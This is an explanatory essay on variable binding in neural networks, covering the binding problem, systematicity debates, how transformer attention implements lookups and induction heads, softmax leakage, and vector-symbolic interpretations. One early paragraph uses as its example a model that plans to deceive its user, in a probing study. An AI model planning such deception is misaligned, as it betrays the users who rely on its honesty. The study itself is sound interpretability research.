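# Dynamic variable binding through attention in neural networks

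## Variables, fillers and the binding problem

Variable binding means temporarily linking a placeholder to whatever fills it. In a computer program, the line `x = 3` links the name x to the number 3, and a later line can link x to something else. People seem to do something similar when they understand a sentence. An artificial neural network consists of simple numerical units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights. This description includes no operation equivalent to the equals sign. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether networks need one, and several now argue that attention, the central operation in today's language models, provides it.

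The sentence "cats chase dogs" has two roles, an agent who does the chasing and a patient who is chased. Each role is a variable, meaning a placeholder in a structure or rule that different items can fill. (Work on language tends to use "role" where programmers use "variable", and the terms are interchangeable here.) The item that occupies a variable at a given moment is its filler, or value. For example, "cats" is the filler of the agent role, and if x = 3, then 3 is the value of x. Binding ties the filler to the variable. Unbinding recovers the filler when given the variable, as in answering "cats" to the question "who is chasing?". Gayler, in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, writes binding and unbinding as functions, where the second undoes the first: unbind(a, bind(a, b)) = b.

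"Dogs chase cats" and "Cats chase dogs" have the same words and the same roles, and differ only in their bindings. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) use a higher-stakes example, comparing a model that plans to deceive the user with a user who plans to deceive the model. A list of concepts, or "bag of concepts", is identical for the two. In three language models, they found that a simple classifier could recover who had which role almost perfectly from the full internal activations. When the classifier was given only the small part of the activations that lines up with individual vocabulary words, its accuracy fell close to chance, below its accuracy on a random slice of the same size. Reading concepts from one part of a network may therefore miss their bindings, even when the bindings are present elsewhere.

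Bindings matter most when rules have to apply to them. Henderson (2020), in *The Unstoppable Rise of Computational Linguistics in Deep Learning*, lists what formal grammars have in common: entities, their properties, the relations between them, and rules about which structures can occur. A structured model also represents a situation as entities with properties and relations, to which shared rules apply. For "cats chase dogs", the entities are the cats and the dogs, the relation is chasing, and one rule might be "if x chases y, then y is ahead of x". If x is bound to cats and y to dogs, it follows that the dogs are ahead of the cats. Because the rule refers to its entities only through variables, it applies equally when x is bound to police and y to burglars. Henderson points out that a grammar has a fixed set of rules but no limit on the number of entities, because sentences can be arbitrarily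 long, so each rule has to apply to entities that nobody listed in advance.

### The superposition problem

The binding problem arises when a neural network represents two things at once. Suppose a network has four units, one each for red, blue, square and triangle, each set to 1 when its feature is present.

| Scene | red | blue | square | triangle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
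| blue triangle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| red square and blue triangle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red triangle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red triangle and blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both pairs give (1,1,1,1). Every later layer therefore receives the same input in both cases and must produce the same output, regardless of its size or training. Richer codes do not help by themselves. If r, b, s and t are vectors for the four features, with any number of components, then (r + s) + (b + t) = (r + t) + (b + s), because the order of addition makes no difference.

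*Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) gives an example in which units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. A network that has to name Penny's children, Arthur and Victoria, turns on all four units, which is also the code for Penny and Mike. Repeated items add to the problem. Gayler uses the linguist Ray Jackendoff's sentence "The little star's beside a big star" and notes that adding the vector for star to itself gives only a longer star vector, which doesn't show that there are two stars.

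Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of the difficulty to Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, in 1961. It is usually called the superposition catastrophe, a name that comes from the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* extends Rosenblatt's illustration to six neurons and to yellow or blue triangles and rectangles. Units for position would not solve the problem either, because when one shape is above another, the "upper" and "lower" units are both on and neither is linked to a particular shape.

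Henderson observes that symbolic logic does not have this problem because it has variables. The first scene is red(x) ∧ square(x) ∧ blue(y) ∧ triangle(y), where ∧ means "and". Whatever x and y are, the repeated x ties red to square. Henderson therefore calls the coloured-shapes puzzle the variable binding problem, although it looks like a puzzle about vision. Current work on trained models uses the term in the same way. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines variable binding as associating attributes with their entities, with the colours of three squares as its example.

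An obvious fix is to give every combination its own unit, such as one for red square and another for red triangle, so that the two scenes activate different units. With two colours and two shapes, this takes four units, the same number as coding each feature separately. The lecture note *Variable Binding* uses the example of ten colours and ten shapes, which need 20 feature units but 100 combination units. Adding ten sizes raises these numbers to 30 and 1,000. For roles in sentences, Marcus calculates that 128 fillers and four roles would need 512 units.

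Whole sentences are harder still. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks as models of the mind, argues that units combining a word with its role are not enough. Such units can distinguish "John loves Mary", which activates John-agent, loves and Mary-patient, from "Mary loves John". But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same six units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because Mary-patient doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated. Larger units, such as John-agent-of-loving-Mary, would separate the two, but the number of units would then approach the number of sentences in the language. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* (van der Velde and de Kamps, 2015) cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has 10^20 sentences of twenty words or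 fewer, which by the paper's figures is about a hundred times the number of seconds since the Big Bang.

Even with enough units, the scheme would learn badly, because training on red squares changes the connections of the red-square unit and leaves those of the blue-square unit as they were. Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same point about roles. In the network, John-agent is no more related to John-patient than to "has a handle", because the shared "John" exists only in the designer's labels. Greff and colleagues similarly conclude that features specific to each object lack a common format, which makes objects hard to compare. Marcus allows that brains probably use some combination units, since recordings have found neurons that respond most strongly to a particular object in a particular place. But a unit for "the agent of loving is Dweezil" would have to exist before anyone had heard of Dweezil.

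### Dynamic binding and stored associations

A network can answer many questions about bindings correctly without binding anything. If its training text is full of cats chasing mice, it will complete "cats chase" with "mice", which is usually right. It fails when the cats in the current story are chasing dogs. Marcus borrows an everyday example from Jackendoff and Maja Mataric, in which someone who always parks in lot L parks in lot E one morning. That evening, habit pulls them towards L, but after a moment's thought they remember E, even though they parked there only once and have a well-trained association with L.

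Dynamic binding is the second kind of binding, which a network makes while it runs, for the current input, without changing its trained weights. Greff and colleagues describe the obstacle in terms of routing. In an ordinary network, the architecture and weights largely determine which pieces of information are combined, and both are fixed after training. The weights can store a general ability to bind, but not a particular binding that first arises in an input after training has ended. Van der Velde and de Kamps discuss an example from the computer scientist Jerome Feldman, who tells a listener that his granddaughter Sonnet is brilliant. The listener has never encountered the name or the sentence before, yet can immediately answer "who is brilliant?"

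The number of such bindings a system needs depends on what one counts. Jackendoff analyses the sentence about the two stars at the levels of sound, syntax, meaning and spatial layout, and Gayler counts roughly 130 elements and 160 relations in the result. A listener assembles all of these in the time it takes to understand the sentence, which rules out lengthy training on each new structure. Greff and colleagues put the capacity of human working memory at around three to nine objects, and suggest that a network might also manage with a few at a time. Although Gayler counts relations across every level of analysis and Greff and colleagues count only separate objects held in mind, language demands far more by either measure than a demonstration with two coloured shapes.

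Jackendoff argued that language needs equivalent structures in working memory and long-term memory. Gayler notes that typical networks store working-memory structures as patterns of activation and long-term structures as connection weights, which are very different formats.

"The binding problem" also refers to the question of how a unified conscious experience arises from processing spread over many parts of the brain. Feldman (2012), in *The Neural Binding Problem(s)*, separated at least four problems that go by the name: general coordination, the binding of local features, variable binding, and the subjective unity of perception. Greff and colleagues set the last of these aside in a footnote. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, which is about consciousness, makes the same distinction and classes perceptual and cognitive binding as functional problems. The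 distinction is easy to maintain for variables, since `x = 3` is a complete case of variable binding and nobody takes it as evidence of experience.

### Systematicity and rules for any filler

Fodor and Pylyshyn base their main argument on the fact that any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity. A traveller who learns a language from a phrase book lacks it, and can memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. They argue that thought is systematic too, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They expect the same of animals, and would be surprised to find one that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never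 learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

Fodor and Pylyshyn infer that the best explanation for why the abilities come in pairs is that the two mental representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements. In their view, the networks of the day had units that excite or inhibit one another but no representations with parts, so they could not be the right account of the mind at the level of thought. They granted that a network could implement a symbol system. An older argument began from productivity, the ability to understand indefinitely many sentences, and a critic could reject it by denying that any finite creature has an unlimited ability. The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it does not assume an unlimited ability.

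A trained network can happen to handle both sentences, just as a phrase book can happen to contain both. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that this doesn't explain why the two abilities go together, because nothing about the network ensures that if it can handle one sentence, it can handle the other. Correct answers on both sentences therefore don't settle the matter. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, recount a test proposed by the philosopher Gareth Evans. A language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form 100 sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and how to combine them, while another has memorised 100 separate meanings. They behave identically on those 100 sentences. To tell them apart, the test introduces a new name, z, in the single sentence Fz and checks whether each speaker also understands Gz and Hz.

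Marcus's challenge concerns rules over variables, such as "the output equals the input", which hold for any filler, familiar or not. In one of his supporting simulations, he trained a small network to copy four-digit strings that all ended in 0, such as 1010 and 0100, and then gave it 1111. People shown the same examples answer 1111, but the network generally answered 1110.

The reason is the standard training method, backpropagation, which changes the weight of a connection from unit i to unit j by an amount proportional to a_i × δ_j, where a_i is the activation of the sending unit and δ_j is the error signal at the receiving unit. The last input unit was 0 in every training example, so the weights leading out of it never changed. At an output unit, δ_j depends only on that unit's own target, so learning to copy the other three digits doesn't train the last output unit to copy. Marcus calls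 this training independence. Hidden units between input and output share some influence, but too little to extend the copying rule to the last digit. He adds that the network's answer is statistically sound, because the probability of a final 1 in the training data was zero.

He got the same result with words. A sentence-prediction network with one unit per word learned "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily" but did not continue "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Seven-month-old infants appear able to make a comparable generalization. Marcus and colleagues played them two minutes of syllable strings that followed either an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga", or an ABB pattern, and then played strings made entirely of new syllables. The infants looked longer when the new strings broke the pattern they had heard.

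Marcus's criticism is limited to networks that spread a variable over many units and learn by methods like backpropagation. He rejects the blanket statement that networks cannot represent rules, since a network with one input unit, one output unit and a connection of weight 1 copies any number, whether or not it appeared in training. He also does not claim that people always generalise freely. In one experiment, people learned to adjust their pointing to distorted feedback, but they adjusted less at locations further from the trained ones. Binding is one of five abilities he requires of a system: distinguishing variables from their instances, representing relations between variables, binding an instance to a variable (such as 7 to x), applying operations to arbitrary instances, and extracting relations between variables from examples.

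Both texts predate transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models. Russin and colleagues think that these models' fluency in grammar and programming casts doubt on the old verdict but does not show whether the models compose meanings or imitate the results through shortcuts. According to *I Walk the Line* (2026), a study of vision transformers, some researchers had concluded that networks would need strong built-in biases to learn bound representations of objects, and later work has found binding mechanisms in vision, language and multimodal transformers.

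### Four tests of generalisation

Four kinds of test separate binding from memorised association. All of them ask for something that training left out.

| Test | Example from training | Example at test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New combinations of known items | "cats chase dogs", "dogs chase mice" | "dogs chase cats" |
| New fillers | "a rose is a rose" | "a blicket is a blicket" |
| More simultaneous bindings | `x = 3`, `y = 5` | ten variables with ten values |
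| Longer chains of reference | `x = 3`, `y = x` | `x = 3`, `y = x`, `z = y`, `w = z` |

Fodor and Pylyshyn are concerned with new combinations. The version in the table is demanding because "cats" has never been a patient in training; a milder version re-pairs words that have each appeared in both roles. Marcus is concerned with new fillers, and his copying network shows that a network can handle new combinations but fail on new fillers. It could copy unseen strings as long as they ended in 0, because every digit in them had appeared in that position before, but it failed at a digit that was new to its position.

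Increasing the number of simultaneous bindings tests capacity. A network with separate stores for two objects might accept any filler in any combination but be unable to store a third object. Chains of reference test whether a system can use what it retrieves from one binding as the variable to look up next. To find w in the last row of the table, it has to look up w to get z, z to get y, y to get x, and x to get 3.

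## How attention binds a variable to its value

Attention is a lookup. The network compares a vector from one position in a text with a vector from every position it is allowed to read, and returns a mixture in which the best matches count most. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around this operation and wrote it as

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, here called the state, for each token's position. Three trained matrices turn each state into a query vector (what to look for), a key vector (what queries are compared against) and a value vector (what a match returns). The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position. QKᵀ, where ᵀ turns the rows of K into columns, contains the dot product of every query with every key.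 A dot product multiplies two vectors component by component and adds the results. For vectors of fixed length, it is largest when they point the same way.

The number d is the length of a query or key vector, 64 in the original model. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so dividing by √d keeps the scores in the same range for any vector length. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that larger scores would leave gradients too small to train on. Softmax then turns the scores for one query into positive weights that add up to 1, by giving position j the weight exp(score j) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all positions. Multiplying by V averages the value vectors with these weights. (A value vector can carry a value in the sense of `x = 3`, but it can also carry anything else that helped in training.)

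The three matrices stay fixed after training, but the weights in the average depend on the current input, which makes attention a candidate for dynamic binding. The matrices are also the same at every position. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, describe soft attention as equivariant over permutations, which means that shuffling the items shuffles the outputs in the same way. This property alone would erase the difference between "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so transformers add a position code to each token's vector. Language models also use a mask that sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so information flows only from left to right. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, eight in the original model, and each head has its own matrices.

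### A lookup with small vectors

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses the example "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Let Pete be (1,0) and Ann (0,1), and let jam be (1,0) and pie (0,1). Each state has four components, two for a food and two for a person. Suppose an earlier layer has copied each person's code to the position of the food they love. The key matrix selects the food half of the state, and the value matrix selects the person half. At the end of the question, the query matrix turns "pie" into (0, 5√2). Here d = 2, so dividing the dot product of query and key by √2 gives a score of 5 for a match.

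| Position | Key vector | Value vector | Score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| jam | (1,0) | (1,0), Pete | 0 | 0.007 |
| pie | (0,1) | (0,1), Ann | 5 | 0.993 |

The output is (0.007, 0.993), which is almost exactly Ann. If the text is "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam", the two value vectors swap positions and the same matrices return (0.993, 0.007), which is almost exactly Pete.

Without the copying, the positions of "Pete" and "Ann" hold a person and no food, and the positions of "jam" and "pie" hold a food and no person. The query still matches "pie", which gets a weight of 0.980, but the value vector there is (0,0). The other three positions get 0.0066 each, so the output is (0.0066, 0.0066), with Pete and Ann tied. The swapped sentence gives the same output. A stronger query shrinks both numbers but leaves them tied. The key and the value vector at a position both come from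 the state at that position, so a match on "pie" can only return what is stored at "pie".

### Copying, then matching

A lookup like this therefore needs two steps. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of algorithms written directly into transformer weights, gives a construction for the best-known case, the induction head. An induction head finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and predicts the symbol that followed it. In ACABDACDCA, the last symbol is A, the most recent earlier A is at position 6, and C followed it, so the answer is C.

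| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C | A |
| Predecessor, copied by layer 1 | – | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C |

The copying head in layer 1 finds its target by position. In one version, a head at position i gives position j the score 2(i−1)j − j², which is highest at j = i−1. From position 7, positions 5, 6 and 7 score 35, 36 and 35. The head in layer 2 matches by content. Its query at position 10 is A, its keys are the copied predecessors, and its value vectors are the symbols themselves. The query matches the keys at positions 2, 4 and 7, which hold the symbols C, B and C, and a small bonus for later positions breaks the tie in favour of position 7.

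*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for this task. In its construction, the copying layer doesn't need dot products and the matching layer doesn't need position information. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result from matching the last symbol to matching the last k symbols. For a sentence like "Ann loves pie", the copying head has to copy from the subject, which can be a different number of words back in each sentence, but the matching step is unchanged.

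The copying step also has to keep the two words at a position distinguishable. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the state after copying as tᵢ + A·tᵢ₋₁, where tᵢ is the current token's vector, tᵢ₋₁ is the previous token's, and A is a matrix. If A left vectors unchanged, "Ann pie" and "pie Ann" would give the same sum, and the superposition problem would reappear inside a single position. If A maps the copied vector into directions that the current token doesn't use, a later layer can tell which word was copied. In the example above, the separate food and person halves kept the words distinguishable. Arguably, attention binds in this copying step and unbinds in the lookup that follows.

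*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a single layer can't solve this task without the copying on long inputs, unless its size grows with the input. The proof uses a communication game. Alice has a list of k bits, Bob has the number of one item on the list, and Bob must name that bit after a single message from Alice. Alice has to send at least k bits, since Bob might need any of them. The game can be written as one sequence in which a marker chosen by Bob precedes each of Alice's bits, "?" before the bit he needs and 0 before the rest, and another "?" ends the sequence. An induction head at the end would output the bit Bob needs.

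In a single layer, the key and value vectors of each of Alice's bits depend only on that bit and its position, not on Bob's markers. Alice can therefore compute her share of the weighted average alone and send it to Bob, who adds his own. The length of her message in bits is proportional to hmp, where h is the number of heads, m the vector length and p the precision in bits of each number. So hmp must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

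The theorem doesn't rule out one-layer solutions on shorter texts, such as a few thousand tokens for a layer with 8 heads, 512 dimensions and 16-bit numbers (hmp = 65,536). However, Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task and two-layer models were not. The small two-layer models in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reached 99.99% accuracy on a related task. Removing the layer-1 heads' direct contribution to the output, while keeping their input to layer 2, lowered accuracy only to 99.98%. Those heads did contribute directly early in training, perhaps through simpler word associations.

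### Indirection

A network can copy to "pie" something that leads back to Ann, instead of copying Ann's content. Programmers call this indirection. Among its forms, Wattenberg and Viégas distinguish a pointer, which gives the position of an item, from a shared identifier, which works like a customer number that appears in two tables of a database. They write a pointer from token i to position j as tᵢ + A·pⱼ, where pⱼ is the code for position j. With identifiers, two tokens are bound if a particular matrix maps both to nearly the same vector.

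*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a transformer implements a reference. An early token creates the reference, which is copied to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the content to be retrieved, and the other, the pointer, moves to the position that needs the content. Attention at that position then retrieves the content by using the pointer as a query and the address as a key.

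The different forms give the same answer until the text changes. Suppose a network reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and answers "Who loves pie?" with "Ann". A researcher then moves the network's internal result into a run on "Pete loves pie, Tim loves jam". If the result was the name "Ann" itself, the network still answers "Ann". If it was "the person in the second clause", the answer becomes "Tim", and if it was "whoever loves pie", the answer becomes "Pete". Gur-Arieh and colleagues use this kind of swap to identify which forms trained language models pass along.

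Indirection is useful for new fillers because the code for position 5 is the same vector whether "Ann" or "blicket" is there. Every layer that handles the reference can therefore treat an unfamiliar word like a familiar one. Copying content works for "blicket" only if the matrix A preserves its vector as well as it preserves the vectors of words in the training data. However, a positional reference becomes wrong if the list changes after the network creates the reference.

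The causal mask sometimes makes a pointer necessary. In an example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a model reads "Tim loves tea" and is asked "Who loves tea?" To retrieve "Tim" from its own position by matching on "tea", the model would need "tea" to be represented at that position, but the mask prevents later words from being copied to earlier positions. They argue that the model must first retrieve a pointer to Tim, from a position that the pointer can reach, and then follow it.

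Chains of reference repeat the process. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) uses the string baebcabebdea as an example. The last a leads to the b after the previous a, and that b leads to the c after the previous b.

### How softmax leaks

Softmax never gives any readable position a weight of exactly zero, so every lookup returns a little of everything. To see how much, give the correct item a score that is s higher than the scores of n−1 distractors, which all tie. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change softmax, so the distractors can have score 0. Each of them then contributes e⁰ = 1 to the denominator, and the correct item gets the weight

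w = eˢ/(eˢ + n − 1)

Solving for s gives the advantage needed for a chosen weight, s = ln(n−1) + ln(w/(1−w)).

| Items n | Weight of the correct item when s = 5 | s needed for a weight of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.94 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 11.4 |

The required advantage rises by only about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in n, but a network with a fixed advantage of 5 loses most of the signal somewhere between 100 and 1,000 items.

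A weight of 0.13 can be enough to identify the correct filler, depending on what the distractors hold as well as how many there are. At n = 1,000, the correct item still has 148 times the weight of any single distractor, so if the distractors all carry different fillers, the correct one may be easy to identify in the mixture. But if 500 of them carry "Pete", that filler's total weight is 0.44, which exceeds the correct filler's 0.13.

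Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this dilution is unavoidable in a standard transformer. With a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, the scores of a trained head stay within a fixed range. If that range has width δ, no weight over n items can exceed e^δ/n at the usual softmax temperature, and this bound goes to zero as n grows. They also measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores in two of Google's open Gemma language models, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged over heads was 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger. With a spread of 5.69, the top item among 4,000 can get a weight of at most about 0.07. The sharpest head in the smaller model had a spread of 14.78, which is enough for a weight close to 1. The average over heads is therefore a poor guide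 to how well a model can do lookups, since many heads may be doing something else.

In a separate experiment, they trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Sharpening softmax whenever the weights were too spread out, without retraining, raised the last two figures only to 57.7% and 14.0%. Leakage probably doesn't fully explain the decline. When more numbers come from the same range, the largest two are closer together, so the head more often gives its top score to the wrong one.

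One remedy is to multiply the scores by ln n. The advantage s becomes s·ln n, and the weight becomes nˢ/(nˢ + n − 1), which approaches 1 as n grows for any s above 1. Veličković and colleagues note that others have proposed scaling of this kind. Yang and colleagues show that a later feed-forward layer can round away the remaining error. If each stored value is 0 or 1 and the advantage is at least ln(8N), where N is the maximum length, the output is off by at most 1/4 before rounding. For N = 1,000, this requires an advantage of about 9.0.

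Larger scores have their own drawbacks. *SSA* (2025) reports that when inputs of large magnitude widen the gaps between scores, softmax collapses onto a single token, whether or not that token is relevant. Large scores also require either such inputs or large weights in the query and key matrices, and Veličković and colleagues warn that large weights encourage overfitting.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, prove a more encouraging result about learning. For transformers with weights of bounded size, the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the context length. Such transformers can also represent functions that depend on just a few positions, such as lookups. The bound on weight size seems to conflict only mildly with the need for a growing advantage, because ln n grows so slowly.

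### Soft attention and a computer's pointer

Hard attention avoids leakage by giving all the weight to the highest-scoring position. It is the limit of softmax as the scores are multiplied by ever larger numbers, and many proofs about transformers use it because its lookups are exact. Large transformers trained with it tend to work poorly, according to Veličković and colleagues. A small change in the model's parameters usually doesn't change which position scores highest, so gradient-based training gets no signal about how to improve the choice. Soft attention gives every position some weight, so training can adjust all of them. Switching a trained soft model to hard attention is also risky, because wherever the wrong item has the highest score, the right one disappears from the output.

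Even hard attention differs from a pointer in a computer, because a query matches keys by degree, while a pointer gives the exact address of the stored value. Suppose the text also mentions a tart, and the key for "tart" is similar enough to "pie" to score 4 where "pie" scores 5. "Pie" then gets a weight of 0.73 and "tart" gets 0.27. Since e⁴ is about 55, one such near match takes as much weight as 55 unrelated distractors that each score 0, so similar names are a bigger problem for attention than a long text full of unrelated ones. Matching by degree also helps when the question uses a synonym.

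Attention also has no way to overwrite. After `x = 3` and then `x = 5`, a program's memory holds only 5, while a transformer keeps both entries with the same key. Without further information, it returns an even mixture of 3 and 5. Yang and colleagues imitate overwriting when the variable is read, using the same bonus for later positions that broke the tie in ACABDACDCA. The bonus can't be too large, or a recent entry for another variable would outscore an older entry for x. Under hard attention, even a tiny bonus is enough. Under soft attention, if the bonus rises evenly from 0 to 5 over 1,000 tokens, the scores of two assignments ten tokens apart differ by only 0.05, which gives weights of 0.51 and 0.49. To clearly favor the later assignment, the network must scale up all its scores or find a better cue to which assignment is current.

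Dhayalkar (2026) points out in *Attention as Binding* that a language model appends new key and value vectors to a store as it generates each token. A new binding therefore never alters an old one in storage, and any confusion between bindings arises at retrieval. However, the store grows in proportion to the length of the text, and comparing every query with every key takes a number of operations proportional to the square of that length.

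### Attention as vector-symbolic binding

Dhayalkar proposes a more ambitious interpretation, that attention approximates a vector symbolic architecture. Vector symbolic architectures are a family of methods, including Gayler's bind and unbind functions, that represent symbols and structures as long vectors of fixed size. A binding operation ⊗, such as multiplying two vectors component by component, combines a role with a filler. Addition stores several bound pairs in one vector, and a fixed rearrangement of components encodes order. In Dhayalkar's reading, keys are roles, value vectors are fillers, a query is the cue for a role, and softmax performs a soft unbinding. The residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, is then the superposition of bound pairs.

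The analogy is closest for retrieval. Store each pair as an outer product, the matrix vkᵀ that contains every component of the value vector v multiplied by every component of the key k. Adding these matrices and multiplying the sum by a query q gives

(v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q = (k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + …

This is attention without softmax, a form that fast weights use. If the keys are orthogonal and have length 1, a query equal to one key returns exactly the filler stored with it. Softmax attention changes only the coefficients. Dhayalkar's conditions for a good approximation are nearly orthogonal keys, fairly concentrated weights and consistent normalisation. Softmax would pick out the right filler under roughly the same conditions anyway.

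In retrieval from a sum of outer products, an extra pair can add noise to the result but leaves the correct filler at full strength. Softmax attention instead gives the correct filler less weight when there is an extra item, even if the extra item's key is orthogonal to the query.

Attention corresponds less closely to binding. Softmax attention never computes k ⊗ v. A key and a value vector are paired because they come from the same position, and an earlier layer had to bring the information there. The attention weight, which Dhayalkar describes as a binding strength, measures how well a query matches a key, so it concerns retrieval. In a vector symbolic architecture, a bound pair is also a vector of the same kind as its parts, so it can be bound again, as "Ann loves pie" would have to be in "Bill knows that Ann loves pie". An attention head outputs a filler separated from its key. To use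 a pair as a unit, the network has to combine its parts in one state, as in tᵢ + A·tᵢ₋₁.

Keys also aren't always roles. In "Who loves pie?", the key is "pie", which is itself a filler, and the variable is something like "the one who loves pie". Other heads might match on a grammatical role or a position. A head also works in only one direction, whereas in a vector symbolic architecture either member of a pair retrieves the other. A head that goes from foods to people can't answer "What does Ann love?" without another head or different matrices.

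*Attention as Binding* is a conceptual paper and reports no experiments. It acknowledges that real attention heads mix several functions and that their keys are not perfectly orthogonal. It proposes ways to measure how closely a head follows the algebra, such as testing how well a filler can be recovered as more pairs are superposed. Wattenberg and Viégas, who surveyed the same ideas two years earlier, thought that binding with matrices resembled what attention layers do, but saw no obvious way to map the tensor-based operations of vector symbolic architectures onto deep networks. They found a largely negative study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but also some signs of tensor-like structure in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

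## The argument that structured models need dynamic binding

Attention can bind, but that doesn't show that a network needs binding. Several authors argue that it does, at least if it has to model situations as entities with properties and relations. They make the case in different ways, but four premises cover most of it. (An argument, in these premises, is an input to a rule, like x and y in "if x chases y, then y is ahead of x".)

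1. A structured domain has no limit on the number of entities, while a limited set of rules governs all of them.
2. A rule carries over to a new entity only if the same parameters apply to whatever fills the rule's argument.
3. Fixed wiring, or a single state vector, cannot choose what fills the argument while the network runs.
4. Attention over a set of vectors can.

If the premises hold, a network that learns a structured domain needs dynamic binding, and attention is one way to supply it. The premises don't imply that attention is the only way, or that every network with attention will learn to bind.

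The first premise comes from the study of grammars. Henderson insists on the unbounded case because a network could memorise any bounded one. No real text is infinitely long, but the premise matters in practice because far more combinations occur in use than in training.

For the second premise, suppose a network has a separate vector for each of ten animals and has to apply the chasing rule to any ordered pair. If every pair has its own connections, the network needs 10 × 9 = 90 copies of the rule, and training one copy doesn't improve the others. An eleventh animal requires 20 new, untrained copies. If the network has one copy of the rule and can send any two animals' vectors to it, the eleventh animal requires no new copies.

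The third premise is the most doubtful. In an ordinary feed-forward network, a unit receives input from the same units whatever the sentence is. A recurrent network such as an LSTM (long short-term memory), which learns what to keep and what to forget as it reads, is more flexible, but it has to fit everything it has read into one state vector. The main difficulty is retrieving values from that vector, because the same trained weights have to find the value of x when the question is about x and the value of y when it is about y. Space is less of a problem, since binding ten variables to one digit each takes about 33 bits, and a vector of 256 32-bit numbers has 8,192.

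Greff and colleagues acknowledge that a recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation with only its state as memory. But they object that the state must then be used both to store the structure and to run the computation, which makes it hard to learn programs that generalise. "Cannot" in the third premise is therefore too strong, and "is unlikely to learn to" would be closer to the evidence.

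### Henderson's bag of vectors

Henderson's version of the argument is about what kind of model a transformer is. Earlier neural parsers, including his own, had recurrent connections that followed the grammatical derivation of a sentence, so that words close together in the tree were also close together in the network. The designer chose this structure, and the network learned the features of each entity. A model with attention can also learn the relations between entities. Henderson therefore thinks transformers should be called "induced-structure models" rather than "sequence models". Word order enters only as a position code, which he treats as another property of each token.

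In Henderson's account, each layer of a transformer holds a bag of vectors, one per entity. The bag can grow without limit, and its vectors are exchangeable, meaning that renumbering them changes nothing, because every position uses the same parameters. Since the network learns nothing specific to a 57th vector, it can handle one without having seen one in training. An LSTM instead has a single vector of fixed size. He concludes that attention-based models have variable binding, unlike sequential LSTMs.

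He also connects the bag to Bayesian statistics, where a model is nonparametric if the number of values needed to describe it grows with the data. As an illustration, he treats the vectors x₁, …, xₙ as a belief about which query q will arrive. Each vector is the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, and vector i has a prior weight proportional to exp(½‖xᵢ‖²), where ‖xᵢ‖ is its length. Multiplying the prior by the distribution gives

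exp(½‖xᵢ‖²) × exp(−½‖q − xᵢ‖²) = exp(q·xᵢ − ½‖q‖²)

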